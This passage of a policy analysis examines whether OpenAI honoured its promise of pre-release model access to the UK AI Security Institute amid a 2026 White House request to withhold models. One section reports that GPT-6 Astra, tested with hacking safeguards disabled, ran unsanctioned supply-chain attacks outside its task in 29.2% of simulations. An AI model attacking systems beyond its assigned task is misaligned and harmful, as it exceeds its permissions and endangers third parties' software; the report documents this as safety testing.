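| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | November and December 2025 | Not checked | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Not checked | Hacking tests, on an unknown date | OpenAI |
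| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Not checked | Hacking tests, on an unknown date | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Yes | Hacking and safeguard tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026, after a limited preview | Yes | Hacking, sabotage, monitoring and safeguard tests | OpenAI |

GPT-5.4 is the most important of the open cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first general-purpose model with protections designed for a high level of hacking ability, so it was an obvious candidate for a government test. The institute did test it at some point, since the GPT-5.5 system card quotes GPT-5.4's scores for comparison. But the institute could have run those tests before the release or weeks after it, when any customer could have run similar ones.

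As with the models before o1-preview, a lack of public reports of testing does not show that OpenAI withheld access. Of the posts UK AISI had listed online by August 2026, only two have titles that name a particular OpenAI model (o1 and GPT-5.5). No title mentions GPT-5.6, although the institute tested it more broadly than either of those models. The public might never have learned of those tests if OpenAI had left a few paragraphs out of the GPT-5.6 system card.

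The lack of a public statement doesn't show that OpenAI gave access, either. If OpenAI refused a request, neither the company nor the institute would have much reason to announce it. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a refusal from an unpublished test, and the five confirmed cases are a minimum.

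## The American request of September 2026 to hold models back

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. News of a reversal came less than three weeks after news of the request. Anthropic held a model back in the meantime, but no source says that OpenAI did. The request still raises the question of whether "committed" in Sunak's announcement meant that OpenAI would give Britain early access even if its own government asked for a delay that could prevent it.

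### Washington's say over releases

The Trump administration already had considerable influence over who could use new American models. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" through which AI companies would share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. The order ruled out turning the process into a "licensing regime", according to a news article from that month, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI executives said at the time that the process did not exist yet.

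The administration had also shown that it could give orders when it sent Anthropic an export control directive that month, after which the company withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. About two weeks later, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

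In early August American officials met technology executives to finalise a pre-release security review of "closed" models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies affected and adds that it was unclear how the government would enforce the review. The planned review gave OpenAI good reason to take a White House request seriously, even one with no legal force.

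### What the White House asked for

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, faster and cheaper models in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from earlier that month. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the American government had tested them.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's story and Bloomberg's follow-up. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model". On 25 September a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. OpenAI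 declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either outlet.

The evidence for the request is good, since an official on each side spoke about it, though neither was named. It is less clear how forceful the request was. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) called it a request, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, later wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. No report mentions a legal instrument like June's directive to Anthropic.

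The official's reason makes some sense for a model that is skilled at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A government warned about such a model could repair its own networks first. But this is a better argument for delaying a public launch than for keeping the model from an ally's testers. The official's reason hardly applies to Sol and Luna, which were already on sale when the story was published.

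The request also concerned the order of testing, so its effect on Britain depended on how long the American tests took. If OpenAI gave the American government a model 30 days before launch, as the June order envisaged, two weeks of American tests would leave the institute about 16 days, and 30 days of tests would leave it none. Sixteen days is more than the institute could have had with o1-preview, if its access to that model began after the American agreement.

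### What OpenAI did

Kelly (2026) comes closest to saying that OpenAI complied. Kelly's ITPro article, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, opens with the claim that the institute "won't be granted access" to new models from either company. But Kelly bases this on Politico's account of the request, which is not evidence that OpenAI withheld a model, and had no answer from either company by publication.

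The case against Anthropic is much stronger. Politico reported that the company had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, and Anthropic announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Stan cites no comparable evidence about OpenAI.

Kelly's article suggests that the request covered Sol and Luna. If so, it could have affected early access to them only if it reached OpenAI before 22 September. OpenAI could then have withheld both models until launch, or the institute could have tested them before the request arrived. The institute may also never have wanted access to them. It chooses models partly by risk, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes them as more affordable models trained with methods similar to Astra's, so a team that had just tested Astra might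 reasonably have spent its time on other work.

AISI must have had Astra before OpenAI's first customers did. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, states that the institute tested the model "before its public release". That could mean before Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, or before it went to paying users over the following days. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, already has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily others can monitor it.

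OpenAI also gave UK AISI more access than a customer gets. It turned off the classifiers that block hacking so the testers could see what the model would attempt without them. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack on software projects outside its task in 29.2% of the simulated tests.

If the official was right that American testing came first for "every new frontier model", then Britain got early access to Astra even though the Americans tested it first. But the policy may equally have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Neither government has published when it received Astra.

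GPT-6.2 came after the reversal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 37 days after the Telegraph reported that the institute could have early access again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives hacking results for the new version of Astra. The institute had tested the model with the hacking safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was again giving it special access. But the institute could have run the tests after launch, in the two weeks between the system card and the results, so the dates alone do not establish early access.

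| Release | Date | Pre-release access for the institute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes | AISI and OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Not established | The request may have covered them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 (system card) | Not established | AISI tested it with safeguards disabled, on an unknown date |

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary of the story, the institute regained access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes. The Reuters version, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), says only that American developers "can give" Britain early access without coming into conflict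 with the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Permission to share a model does not oblige a company to share it. The change put OpenAI back where it had been before the request, with a voluntary agreement and no American objection.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published, so the restriction probably lasted longer, at least for Anthropic.

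### Why Britain could not insist

Narayan had to lobby because the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to place legal requirements on them. More than two years later, the institute still had no power to demand access to a model. In October 2026, according to Butcher, Narayan was about to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure. As described, the amendments would not require OpenAI to show the institute anything.

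A British law requiring OpenAI to share its models would have helped against a request, because the company could have cited that duty to the White House. The American government would then have had to issue a formal order or drop the request. The law would have helped less against a formal order, which would have left OpenAI with contradictory duties in two countries. Britain could have fined the company or kept the model off the British market, but it could not have made American officials allow OpenAI to share the model.

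A serious argument for relying on goodwill is that it worked. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased models, versions with safeguards removed and, for some tests, the models' full reasoning, all without any law requiring it. No other foreign government is known to have had comparable access from OpenAI. A company legally required to share a model might give only the minimum help with it, and the institute's most useful work with OpenAI depended on frequent meetings and private tools that would be hard to specify in a statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests.

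The arrangement was weak because Britain needed the American government's goodwill as well as OpenAI's. An American office could put it in doubt without a new law and, as far as anyone has reported, without consulting London first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want it to develop other work, such as supporting British firms that check AI systems. That would make the institute less vulnerable to another American request, but the government would not learn from it what an unreleased OpenAI model can do.

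A law could also guarantee a minimum, such as a set number of days of access to each major model, and leave deeper cooperation to voluntary agreement. Companies might treat the minimum as all they had to provide, but after September 2026 that risk looks smaller than the risk of having no guaranteed access.

### Broken, excused or conditional

Suppose OpenAI had finished a major model in late September, kept it from the institute because the White House asked, and launched it before the British had seen it. Whether that would have broken the June 2023 promise depends on what the promise allowed for and what choices OpenAI had.

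OpenAI could fairly argue that the promise always had an unstated condition, "unless American law forbids it". Everyone involved in 2023 knew that the company was American, and nobody can sensibly promise a foreign government to break the law at home. The Bletchley text also recognised a special role for governments in checking models developed in their own countries.

It is much less fair to read the promise as having an exception for when an American official asks OpenAI not to share a model. Sunak announced no such exception, and it would remove much of the promise's value, because Washington is most likely to object to sharing the most dangerous models, which Britain has most reason to test.

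A better defence is that the promise still applied but the request excused OpenAI from keeping it. After what happened to Anthropic in June, OpenAI could have expected a formal order if it refused, so its compliance was only partly voluntary. Britain would have lost access under that order anyway, and OpenAI would have damaged its relations with Washington for nothing.

But OpenAI could still have satisfied both governments by postponing the launch. As reported, the White House asked for American tests to come first, not for OpenAI to release the model before the British had tested it. A delay of a few weeks could be expensive, especially with competitors about to launch, but expense alone does not usually excuse a broken promise. OpenAI would have a good excuse only if the Americans refused to let the institute have the model at all, or took so long that waiting became unreasonable. Even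 then, OpenAI should have told the institute why it was withholding the model and shared it once the objection ended.

In the imagined case, OpenAI would have broken a promise of access before release, though under pressure that makes the breach easier to forgive. It could still have kept Sunak's literal words by giving the institute priority access after the launch. If it had only given the British access after the Americans, with enough time left for useful tests, it would not have broken the promise, since "priority" need not mean priority over the American government.

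Nobody has shown that OpenAI faced this choice. Sol and Luna are the most likely case, but whether OpenAI faced it with them depends on two undisclosed dates: when the request reached OpenAI and when, if ever, the institute first received the models.
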